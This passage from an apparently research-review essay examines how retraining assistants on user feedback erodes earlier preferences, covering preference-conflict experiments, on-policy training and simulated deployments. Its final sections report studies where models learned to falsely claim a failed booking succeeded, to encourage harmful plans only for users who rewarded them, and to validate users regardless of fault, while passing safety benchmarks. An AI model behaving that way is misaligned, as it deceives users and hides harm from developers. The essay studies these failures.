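The biggest gap is between training on labelled tasks and training on users' reactions. A maths dataset supplies a correct answer to each problem but contains no feedback on refusals. User feedback can directly reward the wrong behaviour, as when people praise an assistant for helping with an improper request. Sabbaghi and colleagues came closer to user feedback by training models to score highly with a reward model on 15,000 prompts. Answers became longer, including answers to harmful requests, and safety fell as helpfulness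 rose. But the feedback came from a reward model rather than a population of users, and its scoring criteria stayed fixed throughout.

The experiments on labelled tasks show that a developer can usually prevent forgetting when the new data don't cover safety, but they don't establish whether the same methods would work when the feedback conflicts with safety, as it did in Meta's experiment with heart emojis.

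## Experiments on the loss of earlier preferences

Updating an assistant on maths can weaken its refusals even if the training data contains no harmful requests. When an assistant is trained on one preference and then another, the second can also conflict directly with the first. Bhandari and colleagues studied this conflict using four pairs of preferences. For each pair, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on one preference and then the other, in both orders, and measured both preferences after each stage.

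Two of the pairs are helpfulness and harmlessness. In HH-RLHF, a collection of human choices between answers, the two preferences share almost no requests. In PKU-SafeRLHF, many of the harmlessness choices are between a refusal and a plainly dangerous answer, so harmlessness is much easier to learn. The third pair, from HelpSteer2, is verbosity and coherence. The fourth, from UltraFeedback, is instruction following and honesty, which mostly favour the same answers.

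### What the second preference did to the first

The table shows results for the first preference in each order. The margin is the average preference margin against the original model, and accuracy is the share of test pairs with a positive margin. The original model has a margin of 0 and an accuracy of 50%.

| Dataset | First preference | Second preference | Margin of the first, before and after the second | Accuracy, before and after |
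|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | 0.925, 0.707 | 67.0%, 61.4% |
| HH-RLHF | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | 0.731, 0.228 | 66.1%, 55.4% |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity | Coherence | 4.048, 3.776 | 86.1%, 80.1% |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherence | Verbosity | 0.925, 0.720 | 66.0%, 57.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | 14.071, 16.930 | 95.6%, 95.9% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | 0.622, 1.230 | 67.3%, 57.4% |
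| UltraFeedback | Instruction following | Honesty | 8.195, 15.114 | 85.1%, 87.8% |
| UltraFeedback | Honesty | Instruction following | 5.331, 13.114 | 82.4%, 84.1% |

The losses are clearest in HH-RLHF, where the margin fell 24% for harmlessness and 69% for helpfulness. Both margins still ended above the original model's. In UltraFeedback, each preference improved when the model trained on the other.

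The harmlessness margin in PKU-SafeRLHF rose during helpfulness training. Bhandari and colleagues attribute this to the strength of the safety signal, but overlap between the two preferences is at least as likely an explanation. Helpfulness training with no harmlessness stage before it raised harmlessness accuracy from 50% to 73.5%. The preferred helpful answers in this dataset are mostly benign, so learning to prefer them also teaches some harmlessness. The result therefore doesn't show that a strong safety preference would survive feedback that rewards unsafe answers.

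In the reverse order, the helpfulness margin doubled while its accuracy fell by 9.9 points. This can happen when the margins of a few pairs change a lot. Suppose seven pairs out of ten have a margin of 1.0 and three have −0.3, for an average of 0.61. If two pairs rise to 10, four end at 0.5 and four at −2.4, the average doubles to 1.24 but only six pairs are positive. The falling accuracy is the better evidence, as Bhandari and colleagues also conclude.

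### Erasure or conflict

Training in both orders helps separate forgetting from conflict between the two datasets, because the first stage of each order shows how training on one preference affects a model that hasn't yet trained on the other.

| Preference tested | Training applied | Change in margin without earlier training on the tested preference | Change in margin after earlier training on it |
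|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness (HH-RLHF) | Helpfulness | −0.362 | −0.218 |
| Helpfulness (HH-RLHF) | Harmlessness | −0.508 | −0.503 |
| Verbosity | Coherence | −0.363 | −0.273 |
| Coherence | Verbosity | −0.005 | −0.205 |
| Harmlessness (PKU-SafeRLHF) | Helpfulness | +1.318 | +2.859 |
| Helpfulness (PKU-SafeRLHF) | Harmlessness | +0.761 | +0.608 |
| Instruction following | Honesty | +6.152 | +6.919 |
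| Honesty | Instruction following | +7.471 | +7.783 |

The direction of change is the same in every row, and the size is similar in most. Harmlessness training lowered the helpfulness margin by about 0.5 whether or not the model had just trained on helpfulness. Much of what looks like forgetting in HH-RLHF is therefore probably conflict between the datasets, which replay couldn't fully resolve.

The accuracy results support this less clearly. Verbosity training raised coherence accuracy by 1.2 points in a model without coherence training but lowered it by 9.0 points in a model that had it. Helpfulness in PKU-SafeRLHF followed the same pattern, rising 1.4 points and falling 9.9. If training erased any earlier preferences in these experiments, it probably did so in the two cases where accuracy fell.

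A developer could make the same comparison before an update by training the original model on the new feedback and checking which older preferences change. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's results suggest that this test may be unreliable for refusals, since training on science questions reduced Llama's safety far more when those questions came last. Measuring a margin would at least detect the early weakening that ASR misses.

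Each order had only one training run, so small differences may not repeat. The experiment also lacks a jointly trained model and a replay version, either of which would have shown how much of the loss was avoidable.

### Strong and weak preferences

Bhandari and colleagues also compared weakly and strongly held preferences. The next table shows how much the per-token gap changed for the weakest and strongest quarters of the test pairs, with signs reversed so that negative numbers mean a loss.

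| Preference tested | Later training | Weakest quarter | Strongest quarter | Pairs that improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness (HH-RLHF) | Helpfulness | −0.025 | −0.009 | 47.5% |
| Helpfulness (HH-RLHF) | Harmlessness | 0.000 | −0.093 | 39.3% |
| Verbosity | Coherence | −0.011 | +0.083 | 60.9% |
| Coherence | Verbosity | +0.035 | −0.019 | 43.1% |
| Harmlessness (PKU-SafeRLHF) | Helpfulness | +0.032 | +0.151 | 71.8% |
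| Helpfulness (PKU-SafeRLHF) | Harmlessness | +0.017 | +0.064 | 51.3% |
| Instruction following | Honesty | +0.106 | +0.805 | 80.8% |
| Honesty | Instruction following | +0.019 | +1.027 | 78.3% |

Gaps that were large by chance usually shrink, which could explain part of the loss among the strongest helpfulness pairs in HH-RLHF. This also fits the coherence results well, where the weakest quarter rose and the strongest fell, but it can't explain the five rows in which the strongest quarter gained most. In UltraFeedback, the second stage seems to have continued the effect of the first, widening gaps that were already wide.

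The results for verbosity conflict. The total margin fell by 7%, but the per-token margin widened on 61% of pairs. The preferred answers in this set are longer, and dividing by length changes how much each answer counts. Whether the model appears to have lost some of its preference for long answers therefore depends on which margin is used.

### Gradients at right angles

Bhandari and colleagues tested whether the second preference undid the first by pulling the weights back, which should make their gradients point in opposing directions. They measured the cosine similarity between the two gradients during the second stage, where −1 means opposite directions. The averages ranged from −0.007 to +0.028, so the gradients were almost at right angles. They conclude that direct opposition is probably not the main cause of the loss and suggest indirect drift instead, but call the evidence suggestive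 because it covers only the LoRA weights and one fixed batch of old examples.

The evidence is weaker than that. In UltraFeedback, training on each preference strongly improved the other, yet the gradient cosines were only +0.004 and −0.001. A measure that misses such strong agreement could easily miss opposition too. Gradients from small batches are noisy, and even two batches from the same dataset may be nearly orthogonal. Measuring the cosine between such batches would have provided a baseline for these figures.

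They also compared the adapter's movement in the second stage with the adapter from the first, and again found the two at right angles. We can learn very little about forgetting from this comparison. LoRA starts with random numbers in one of its two matrices and zeros in the other. With the usual initialisation, the random numbers for this model and rank have a combined length of about 48.9 before training, and the adapters after stage one have lengths between 48.8 and 49.4. The comparison was therefore almost entirely with random starting values, and nearly any update would be at right angles to those.

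### Why margins can mislead

A margin can rise while the chosen answer becomes less likely. Suppose the log-probability of the chosen answer falls from −40 to −60 and that of the rejected answer falls from −41 to −90. The margin between them grows from 1 to 30, but the model is now about 485 million times less likely to write the chosen answer. It will write something else, and the margin doesn't measure whether that is better or worse than either answer in the pair.

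Very large margins are also hard to interpret. With a β of 0.3, the harmlessness margin of 14.071 means that the odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one have grown by a factor of about 10²⁰ on an average pair. The later rise to 16.930 multiplies them by roughly another 14,000, but users would be unlikely to notice because the rejected answer already had no realistic chance. A small drop in margin on pairs whose two answers are about equally likely could matter far more.

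### Methods for repeated preference training

Research on protecting preferences over several rounds began with small sequences of tasks. *LifeAlign* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes the design of CPPO, a 2024 method. Its developers split one dataset of Reddit summaries in two, used supervised fine-tuning on one half and reinforcement learning on the other, then tested the model on the first half. This can measure backward transfer, but only between two halves of the same task, where little can conflict.

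*COPR* (2024) extended the sequence to three datasets: HH-RLHF, Reddit summaries and film reviews. It addresses a weakness of replaying preference pairs with DPO, which always rewards a wider gap between the two answers. Replaying an old pair can therefore push the model well past the preference it originally learned, and the model may overfit the few pairs in the buffer. The method instead calculates a target share for each answer:

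Target share ∝ old probability × e^(reward/β)

With two answers, the rewards are +0.5 for the better one and −0.5 for the worse. If the old model found them equally probable and β is 0.5, the target is 88% for the better answer and 12% for the worse, and training stops changing the probabilities once they reach that target. On later updates, the method uses stored examples to measure the model's distance from the old targets. If the distance exceeds its value at the start of the update, the penalty for old examples rises automatically. Like A-GEM, this is meant to stop the old objectives from getting worse, but it also lets the penalty for one old task grow without changing the others.

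LifeAlign uses six datasets, including helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness. It changes DPO so that pairs the model already handles well produce smaller updates. If s is the probability that the chosen answer wins, as implied by the margin, the loss becomes:

Loss = −(1 − s)² × log s

Compared with DPO, the method's pull on a pair is 22% stronger at a margin of −2, 40% weaker at 0 and 96% weaker at +2. The new factor is only 0.25 at a margin of 0, where new pairs start out, although Li and colleagues argue that it stays close to 1 for pairs the model hasn't learned. The method therefore slows new learning somewhat, so a comparison with DPO should match the two on how much they learn from new pairs.

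LifeAlign also replays old pairs, adding 20% of each new task's data to a buffer and discarding the oldest pairs when the buffer is full. If an assistant's safety training came first, this method discards the safety examples before any others.

A third part of the method edits the adapter after training. It removes small movements as noise, then shrinks the part of the update that lies along the directions of earlier updates. For example, if an earlier update moved the weights along (1, 0), a scaling factor of 0.2 turns a new update of (3, 4) into (0.6, 4), and one of (−3, 4) into (−0.6, 4). Li and colleagues call the part they shrink a conflict, although in the first case the new update reinforces the earlier one.

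Both papers claim better results than existing continual-learning methods. *COPR* bases this claim on reward scores, GPT-4's judgements and human ratings. Since both methods include replay, the most informative baseline is ordinary DPO with the same buffer and number of steps. Bhandari and colleagues, by contrast, report backward transfer directly, such as −0.218 for harmlessness in HH-RLHF, but they tested no method for preventing this loss.

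### Learning from the model's own answers

DPO, as used in these experiments, trains on answers collected in advance. Reinforcement learning instead trains on answers from the current version of the model, which researchers call on-policy training. Two papers from autumn 2025 found that on-policy training causes much less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) used reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths, chemistry questions and tool use. Reinforcement learning gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, with no penalty for drifting from the original model. Supervised fine-tuning on maths and chemistry used correct solutions written by larger models. They trained dozens of versions with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach between learning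 the new tasks and keeping older abilities. Reinforcement learning left scores on six unrelated tests nearly unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new tasks only by losing older abilities. On the chemistry questions, supervised fine-tuning caused this loss in models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, trained Llama and Qwen models to follow instructions, answer knowledge questions and solve number puzzles. The table gives results for their two largest models in percentage points. Gain is the improvement on the trained task, and drop is the average loss on other tasks, including two safety tests. The reinforcement learning method is GRPO, in which the model writes several answers to each request and training favours those that score above the group's average.

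| Model and trained task | Fine-tuning gain | Fine-tuning drop | GRPO gain | GRPO drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

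GRPO learned less about following instructions, so part of its advantage there may come from changing the model less. On puzzles, it learned more than twice as much and still lost nothing on average. The drop is averaged over several tasks, so refusals may still have been harmed.

Some of the damage from fine-tuning may be a change of habit rather than a loss of ability. On AlpacaEval, which compares a model's chat answers with GPT-4's, Llama 8B won 41.6% of comparisons before training, 42.0% after GRPO on arithmetic puzzles, and none after fine-tuning on puzzles. Fine-tuning is unlikely to have erased all of the model's conversational ability. The model may have started treating every request as a puzzle, in which case a handful of ordinary conversations might restore much of its earlier performance.

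### Why on-policy training helps

Reinforcement learning differs from supervised fine-tuning in several ways, so both teams removed the differences one at a time. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a model only on its own correct answers, and it retained old abilities about as well as with GRPO. A model trained with SimPO, which learns from stored pairs of good and bad answers much as DPO does, lost about as much of its earlier ability as one trained with supervised fine-tuning. Learning from wrong answers therefore does not explain why models forget less under reinforcement learning.

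Chen and colleagues removed GRPO's penalty for drifting from the original model and found little difference, except when Llama models trained on instructions. They also tried REINFORCE, an older algorithm without GRPO's comparison within groups. It usually learned less, but its average drop never exceeded 8 points. Supervised fine-tuning on correct answers from the original model still caused severe forgetting, but forgetting was mild or absent when the model wrote new answers before each pass over the data. The answers evidently need to come from a recent version of the model, though not necessarily the latest.

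Shenfeld and colleagues offer an explanation based on how far training moves a model from its original version. Suppose a model answers a question with A 40% of the time and B 10% of the time, both acceptable, and is wrong the other 50%. Rewarding every correct answer equally can preserve the ratio between them, so the model ends up giving A 80% of the time and B 20%. Fine-tuning on stored examples of B pushes the model towards giving B every time. Both models would always be right, but the KL divergence from the new model to the old is 0.69 for the first and 2.30 for the second. The researchers prove that reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward finds the closest model to the original that always succeeds, under idealised conditions that real neural networks don't fully meet.

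One experiment tested whether the distance between the old and new models predicts forgetting. It used a small network that had learned to recognise clothing and to label handwritten digits as even or odd, with any even digit counting as a correct label for an even number. The network was then trained further on digits alone and tested on what it had forgotten about clothing. The KL divergence from the old model to the new, measured only on digits, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. Measures of how far the weights had moved, including one that used Fisher information as EWC does, explained between 34% and 58%.

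They also calculated which correct labels were closest to the original network's outputs. A network trained on those labels with supervised fine-tuning forgot even less than one trained with reinforcement learning, which is good evidence that the choice of answers matters more than the algorithm. In language models, though, distance from the original model's outputs explained only 71% of the variation in forgetting.

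Chen and colleagues dispute the general rule. Across their models and tasks, the correlation between distance and forgetting was 0.52. Pooling the tasks probably understates the relationship, because puzzles gave far larger distances than knowledge questions, but the rule sometimes fails within single tasks too. They published distances for two small models on three tasks each, with two kinds of supervised fine-tuning. In four of those six comparisons, the version that had moved further from the original forgot less. GRPO had the smallest distance and the least forgetting in all six cases, so distance separates GRPO from supervised fine-tuning but doesn't reliably rank the fine-tuned models against each other.

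Their own explanation starts from a simulation in which one bell curve represents old knowledge and another represents the new task. A model that could form only one curve forgot slightly more under the analogue of reinforcement learning than under that of fine-tuning. When the model had two curves, reinforcement learning moved one to the new task and left the other in place. The second version seems closer to reality, because a language model can behave differently for different kinds of request. But as the new task got further from anything the model already did, the model began to forget under reinforcement learning too.

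### Public models give a less clear picture

Harmon and colleagues found that models trained by reinforcement learning forgot in similar ways to models fine-tuned on reasoning examples, so they grouped the two together. They compared each public model with the model it was trained from, so the data, the amount of training and the developer's skill all varied along with the method. Their study is a good record of what finished models lose, but it can't isolate the effect of the method.

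Some of their cases fit the controlled experiments. Models fine-tuned on a narrow set of coding problems forgot a lot, while Intellect-2, trained by reinforcement learning, hardly forgot anything. But Intellect-2 hardly improved either, so it may just have changed very little. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct does not fit them. Its developers trained it with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, yet it forgot across many categories and sometimes wrote random text in several languages.

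Several of the fine-tuned models were trained on answers from DeepSeek-R1, which had gone through reinforcement learning. Both controlled studies found that fine-tuning on answers from a reinforcement-learning run reduced forgetting, so this training might narrow the gap between the two groups. This explanation is only partial, because DeepSeek-R1 is a different and much larger model than the ones trained on its answers, and its answers may differ greatly from what those models would have written.

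The controlled studies are better evidence about cause because they trained the same models on the same tasks. I expect on-policy training to reduce forgetting when other factors are equal, but those factors often differ among the public models.

### From correct answers to user approval

Rewarding an assistant only for correct puzzle solutions does not require it to stop refusing harmful requests. User approval, however, can reward the behaviour that safety training removed. Suppose an assistant refuses a harmful request 99% of the time and users approve only when it complies. Every model that always wins approval, including the one closest to the original, must then always comply, so staying close to the original does not protect an earlier preference when the reward requires losing it.

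On-policy training may slow the damage, because it can reward only answers the model writes. If the model refuses a request 99% of the time, there is a 5% chance that at least one of five answers complies, five being the number Chen and colleagues used. With 64 answers, the number Shenfeld and colleagues used, the chance is 47%. Fine-tuning on logged answers that users liked would train the model to comply from the first step.

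Training on approval also has no natural stopping point. A right-or-wrong reward can't increase once every puzzle answer is correct, but a reward model trained on users' reactions can usually give a slightly higher score to a longer or more flattering answer. Collecting ratings from many users partly cancels out random errors, but not a shared liking for flattery. The experiments with learned rewards are less encouraging than those with puzzles, since safety fell both in Meta's experiment with heart emojis and in Sabbaghi and colleagues' training with a reward model.

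Feedback also goes out of date, because a rating applies to an answer from the version in use at the time, and after several updates the assistant might never write that answer. Cursor's five-hour cycle keeps the rated version close to the current one. Training on a year of saved ratings is closer to supervised fine-tuning on old answers, which caused heavy forgetting in Chen and colleagues' tests. The SimPO result suggests that DPO on pairs written by other models has the same weakness.

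Testing this properly would require training separate copies of one assistant on the same user feedback, one with reinforcement learning, one with DPO and one with supervised fine-tuning, then comparing their attack success rates and over-refusal at equal levels of user approval.

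## Simulations of assistants updated over weeks or months

A deployed assistant's answers partly determine the data it is later trained on. Users react to the current version's answers, the developer trains the next version on those reactions, and users then react to the new version's answers. If users reward a mistake, the next version makes it more often, which gives users more chances to reward it again. Two-stage experiments leave out this loop because researchers choose the second dataset before training starts. Simulations reproduce the loop with programs in place of users.

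Some simple arithmetic shows how small errors compound. Suppose a judge decides which of the assistant's attempts to train on, and accepts a share *a* of the successes and a share *b* of the failures. Suppose also that the next version succeeds as often as the accepted attempts did. Then:

Odds of success after the update = (a/b) × odds of success before it

If the judge accepts 60% of successes and 40% of failures, an assistant with a 50% success rate rises to 60%, 69% and 77% over three updates. If the two acceptance rates are swapped, it falls to 40%, 31% and 23%.

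Reliable data limit the damage. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) analyses language models trained repeatedly on a mix of real text and text from earlier versions, and concludes that a fairly small amount of real text keeps them stable. If a tenth of each round's data is real and the rest reproduces the previous version exactly, each round removes a tenth of the remaining error, so about half is gone after seven rounds. User reactions do not guarantee this correction, because they can be wrong in the same direction every time.

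### A year of nightly updates

*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) simulated 127 deployments of small language models, the longest lasting a year. The models were versions of Qwen3 with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. Each day the model attempted 30 tasks, a simulated user reacted to each attempt, and a judge chose which attempts to keep as lessons. Each night the model's LoRA adapter trained on those lessons, with replay limited to the 150 most recent training examples. Regular exams tested the model on fixed tasks that never appeared in training.

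Most runs took place in WebShop, a simulated online shop with 1,000 products. The model reads a request and has 15 steps to find and buy something suitable. The exam score, from 0 to 100, is the average match between request and purchase over 50 requests. A request that ends without a purchase scores 0. In the first experiment, each judge had five 14-day runs, though one self-judging run crashed.

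| Who chose the lessons | Average score on day 14 | Standard deviation across runs |
|---|---|---|
| True outcome | 63.2 | 0.2 |
| User's stated verdict, read without error | 41.6 | 23.1 |
| The model itself | 27.0 | 11.9 |
| The model itself, given the user's words | 23.1 | 17.0 |
| Nobody (no training) | 14.2 | 2.2 |

When true outcomes were used to filter attempts, scores rose from about 13 to 62 within a week and stayed there. The models that judged their own attempts learned almost as fast at first, averaging 55 on day 7 without the user's words and 45 with them. By day 14, all nine of those runs had fallen below their day-7 scores.

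More time didn't help the self-judging model with access to the user's words. Kongsilp ran it five times, for a full year each. Its average peaked at 52 around day 6, fell back to 15 by day 14 and ended the year at 5. A single year-long run with true outcomes stayed between 55 and 64 from day 14 onwards.

These scores mostly measure whether the model finishes a purchase. Before training, it bought something on only 19% of exam tasks, and its purchases averaged 67. After two weeks with true outcomes, it bought something on 99% of tasks, and its purchases averaged 63. Multiplying these figures gives 13 before training and 62 after, so the whole improvement came from finishing purchases, not from choosing better products. A more varied skill might not rise or collapse so abruptly.

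### Thanks for trying

Kongsilp next built a separate model to interpret users' reactions. Its inputs were the request, what the user did next and what the user wrote, but not the assistant's attempt. The model stayed frozen throughout each run, so training the assistant couldn't change its judgments.

The first version worked fairly well with users who reacted plainly. Four of its five runs used at most seven lessons each and scored between 34 and 59 on day 14. Kongsilp then made the simulated users more realistic, so that some complained politely, settled for what they got, or thanked the assistant and gave up.

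The second version of the reader rated some of these conversations as successes even though the user had politely given up. In one, the assistant had bought nothing and the user wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me!" before leaving, yet the reader gave it the top score. Three of the five runs learned from one, two or three such failures on the first night, fell to between 0 and 3 the next day, and never recovered. The other two reached 55 and 57.

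The training method made the damage worse because it counted each step of an attempt as a separate example, so a failure that used all 15 steps weighed about five times as much as a three-step purchase. When Kongsilp gave every attempt equal weight and trained only after five new lessons had accumulated, two of the five runs still ended between 0 and 3.

Developers have had a similar problem with real users. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of chatbots in production, reports that people often give a thumbs-up while exchanging pleasantries at the end of a conversation, much as users of the Meta AI chatbot gave hearts. Models trained to predict these ratings were therefore prone to reward flattery, and the developers did not use them directly as a reward in reinforcement learning.

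Kongsilp's third reader first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict on the result. On the same recorded reactions, it counted 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints as success, compared with 15.8% for the second version. This isn't an independent test, because the third reader's labelling guide included an example almost identical to a message the second version had misread. The third reader also counted fewer plain acceptances as success, 59% compared with 70%.

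### Clean lessons that faded

Four of the five runs with the third reader scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, close to the 63 reached with true outcomes. The fifth collapsed after learning from a single give-up on the first night. Kongsilp extended all five runs to 60 days. The four good runs fell to 36–44 by day 30 and 9–22 by day 60, although only 2% to 10% of their lessons were failures.

These runs had about two lessons a day, compared with 20 or 21 for the runs with true outcomes. Kongsilp leaves the cause of the decline open, partly because earlier runs with even fewer lessons had kept their gains for two weeks. Overfitting to repeated lessons may be part of the cause. The replay buffer held 40 to 50 shopping lessons, so at two a day each lesson stayed for around three weeks, compared with about two days at the faster rate, and the model trained on it roughly ten times as much. A run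 with true outcomes but only two lessons a day would show whether having few lessons is enough to cause the decline.

### Customers who could not see the result

In WebShop, the simulated user always knew whether the purchase was right. Kongsilp's last experiment used τ²-bench, a customer-service test in which the agent changes bookings, orders and phone plans in a database that the customer never sees. Another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, played the customer. The agents practised airline and retail tasks for 30 days, and their exams also included telecom tasks, which they never practised. The table gives the share of exam tasks completed on day 0 and day 30, averaged over three runs.

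| Model and filter | Airline | Retail | Telecom | Lessons that were real successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, true outcomes | 28% → 35% | 11% → 6% | 32% → 10% | 100% |
| 1.7B, customers' reactions | 25% → 2% | 11% → 3% | 33% → 8% | 20% |
| 0.6B, true outcomes | 32% → 32% | 5% → 5% | 32% → 12% | 100% |
| 0.6B, customers' reactions | 35% → 35% | 5% → 5% | 31% → 17% | 20% |

The reader correctly judged that the customers were grateful, but in four out of five accepted conversations the agent had failed without the customer knowing. Reading customers' reactions more accurately therefore cannot reveal these failures.

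Airline tasks show how this compounds. Before any training, the reader accepted 6% of successful airline conversations and 30% of failed ones. Under the formula above, one update on such data would cut the odds of success to a fifth, lowering an agent's success rate from 25% to about 6%. The larger model ended at 2%. This pattern probably arises in part because the right answer on some airline tasks is to refuse the customer's request, and users rarely reward refusals, as in Meta's experiment with heart emojis.

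On retail, the formula predicts improvement, because the reader accepted half of the successes and only 6% of the failures. Scores instead fell from 11% to 3%, although Kongsilp treats changes under about 10 points as noise on exams this small.

### Forgetting or learning the wrong lesson

An assistant can get worse because an update damaged something the new data didn't cover, which is forgetting, or because the new data rewarded failures and the model learned from them as intended. Both produce negative backward transfer, but they need different remedies. Replaying earlier training may restore a forgotten skill, but if the recent lessons are wrong, replaying them teaches them again, as in the WebShop run that collapsed on the first night and stayed at 0 for 60 days.

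For the larger model, the customer-service experiment separates forgetting from learning wrong lessons quite well. The model's telecom score fell by 22 points when the updates used true outcomes and by 25 when they used customers' reactions. Because the fall was similar whether the lessons were right or wrong, it looks like forgetting, or at least the loss of an ability the model had before the updates. The airline score rose to 35% with true outcomes and fell to 2% with reactions, so the wrong lessons caused that fall. But the experiment had no untrained run, so each fall is measured from the same run's first exam.

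Correct lessons can cause forgetting when they cover subjects unevenly. About three-quarters of the lessons chosen by true outcomes came from airline tasks, where the small models succeeded most often. Telecom scores fell in all six runs that used these lessons. Replay balanced across subjects might prevent this, but Kongsilp didn't test it.

In WebShop, models in the collapsed runs ended up buying something on 4% of exam tasks, compared with 19% before training. If they had only forgotten what they had learned, they would have returned to about 19%, so they had probably learned not to buy.

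The steady decline of the self-judging models is harder to classify. Kongsilp tried four adapter designs, including one whose learning rate halved every four days and two that froze older adapters and added new ones. All four averaged 46 to 53 on day 7 and 26 to 38 on day 14. Kongsilp concludes that the quality of the lessons explains the decline, not the adapter. The comparison makes simple overwriting less likely, but replaying a protected set of early successes would have been a stronger test, and none of the designs did this.

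With every judge except the true outcome, the model got a second try after a failure, and successful retries produced preference pairs for DPO. Kongsilp did not test true outcomes with retries or self-judging without them, so some of the decline could come from DPO, whose reference model changed every night, rather than from bad judgement.

Across 97 two-week WebShop runs, the share of failures among the lessons had a rank correlation of −0.81 with the final score. As evidence that wrong lessons lower the score, this is partly circular, because a model that has already collapsed produces mostly failures to learn from. The correlation was −0.61 without the runs that used true outcomes. Among the self-judging runs alone, the share of failures only weakly separated good runs from bad ones.

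The first night gives better evidence, since all runs started at about the same level. Of the 20 runs that relied on a reader of reactions, seven learned from a failure that night, and six of those seven ended between 0 and 3. Only one of the other 13 ended below 28, and it had never learned anything. Adding one failure to the first night's lessons in randomly chosen runs would directly test whether learning from a failure causes the low results.

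Kongsilp worked alone, with very small models and simulated users, though the data and code are public. Kongsilp also wrote the simulated WebShop user whose politeness caused the collapses. The results show how feedback errors can compound, but they don't estimate how much safety a large assistant would lose, because none of the exams measured refusals of harmful requests.

### Simulated users who know the answer

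The simulated users in *MemoryBench*, by Ai, Tang and colleagues (2025), usually know more than real users would, whereas Kongsilp's customers often knew too little to judge the agent. The benchmark combines 11 public datasets of general, academic and legal tasks in English and Chinese. A language model plays the user and is given a persona and the dataset's scoring criteria, which often include a reference answer. It writes a critique, continues or ends the conversation, and gives a satisfaction score, which a program converts into actions such as liking or copying the answer.

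To check whether the simulated written feedback was realistic, Ai and colleagues hired people to write feedback for 200 tasks and asked others to compare the two. The judges found them equally natural and preferred the simulated feedback overall in 59% of comparisons. This shows that the simulated text looks human, but not that real users, who wouldn't have the reference answer, would approve of the same responses.

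Most of the systems in the benchmark store past conversations and look them up later, without changing the model's weights. Using Qwen3-8B, the researchers compared these systems with the plain model on new tasks. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the retrieval column gives the best of four simple search methods.

| Subject | Plain model | Best simple retrieval | MemoryOS, a more complex memory system |
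|---|---|---|---|
| General | 0.652 | 0.658 | 0.589 |
| Academic | 0.715 | 0.719 | 0.621 |
| Legal | 0.464 | 0.501 | 0.429 |

Even well-informed feedback helped little outside legal tasks, and the more elaborate memory system did worse than having no memory. Scores fluctuated considerably as feedback accumulated, especially on academic and legal tasks.

In one baseline, Ai and colleagues did change the weights, by training LoRA adapters on answers that the simulated user had liked. This raised the academic score from 0.715 to 0.719 with 257 examples and the legal score from 0.464 to 0.483 with 221. They trained each adapter for one round and tested it in the same subject, so these results measure new learning rather than forgetting.

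### Harm aimed at a few users

Simulated users can also reward behaviour that safety training was meant to prevent. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, collecting new conversations with each version of the model. They used KTO, a method related to DPO that needs only a good or bad label for each answer.

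Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, users wanted support for something like drug use or violence and approved when the model encouraged them. In another, the model could not complete a travel booking because its booking tool returned an error. It learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, since users couldn't see the error and gave the lie high ratings.

For the therapy-style conversations, Williams and colleagues also varied the share of users who rewarded harmful answers. Even when only 2% of users did so, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encourage their harmful plans, while answering everyone else appropriately. This earned more approval than treating all users alike. An average over all conversations would show at most a 2-point rise in harmful answers, and a test without such users might show no rise. On standard tests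 of flattery and toxicity, the model showed no difference from the original.

The researchers replayed public safety data in every round, up to 75% of the training data, but the model still learned to encourage harmful plans. It scored better on safety benchmarks, which could have misled a developer. The likely reason is that a model can give safe answers to the replayed requests and still behave differently with users who reward harm. Filtering out conversations that another language model labelled harmful worked somewhat better, but in the booking setting the model switched from lying about the booking to talking users out of travelling.

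The experiments are from 2024 and had no real users. Similar behaviour also appeared in Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, so it wasn't limited to one small Llama model.

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) later reproduced the targeting with another model and training method in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on simulated users, some of whom wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They tested the model on 1,000 Reddit posts by people asking whether they were at fault in a dispute, using the forum's verdict as the answer. When users stated their goals during training, the model told at least 96% of those seeking validation that they weren't at fault, whatever the verdict, and became stricter with everyone else.

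When people's goals stayed hidden, the model couldn't distinguish those seeking validation from the rest and became more lenient with everyone. It originally sided with 34% of the people the forum had found at fault, and this rate rose by 3 to 4 points for every 10-point increase in the share of people seeking validation. The rate rose almost as much for people who asked to be told if they were wrong (11 points) as for people who made no request (13 points).

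The model could still distinguish the two groups of posts at least as well as before, so it could still recognise fault, but it sided with the writer on weaker grounds. The Qwen model did not shift in this way when trained without validation-seekers, which is good evidence that the users' preferences caused the change. Standard tests of flattery barely detected the shift.

### What a long simulation has to measure

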